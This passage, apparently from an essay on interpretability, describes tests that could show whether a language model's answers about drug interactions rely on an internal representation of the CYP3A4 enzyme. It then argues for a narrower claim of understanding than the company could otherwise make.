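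- *Information.* The feature should be active for drugs that block the enzyme, even when the text doesn't mention the enzyme, and inactive for other antibiotics.
- *Use.* Removing it should make the model's answers about interactions worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* The feature must be capable of being wrong. Azithromycin, a related antibiotic, hardly affects CYP3A4. If researchers insert the feature while the model reads about azithromycin, the model should wrongly warn against it.

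A feature that passed would be good evidence that the model represents this property of drugs. In Chalmers's terms, we would have found a concept but not yet a belief, because we wouldn't know whether the model connects the enzyme with simvastatin.

Researchers could test this by reversing the effect. Rifampicin, another antibiotic, makes the body produce more CYP3A4, which leaves the patient with too little simvastatin. If researchers copy the model's internal values for this effect into its processing of the question about clarithromycin, the model should predict too little simvastatin instead of too much. With the usual precautions for a mapping between levels, such as repeating the test on an untrained copy of the model, this result would support the claim that the model reaches its answer by way of the enzyme.

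Testing the model's behaviour would show how far the ability extends. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, so memorising every pair would take far more storage than memorising how each drug affects a few enzymes and working out the interactions from that. Researchers could describe an invented drug that CYP3A4 breaks down and ask the model what a patient shouldn't take with it. They could also look for the model's answers in its training data. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match would suggest that the model had memorised the answer, though finding none wouldn't prove that it worked the answer out.

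A random sample of the hospital doctors' questions would show how often the model is wrong about ordinary cases, which may be what the hospital most wants to know. The evidence from inside the model is more useful for questions that doctors rarely ask.

Even if all this went well, the company couldn't say its model understands drug interactions in general. Aspirin and warfarin are dangerous together because both make bleeding more likely, so evidence about CYP3A4 doesn't show how the model handles that pair. If the product looks up interactions in a database, its good answers may come from the database rather than the model. The tests also use current pharmacology as the standard, and it may be wrong about some drugs. None of this evidence would persuade someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness.

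The company could make the narrower claim that when one drug changes how fast CYP3A4 breaks down another, the model usually bases its answer on that effect, even for drugs that are new to it. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model that did this would count as understanding interactions of that kind. The narrower claim would also help a doctor decide when to ask a pharmacist instead.
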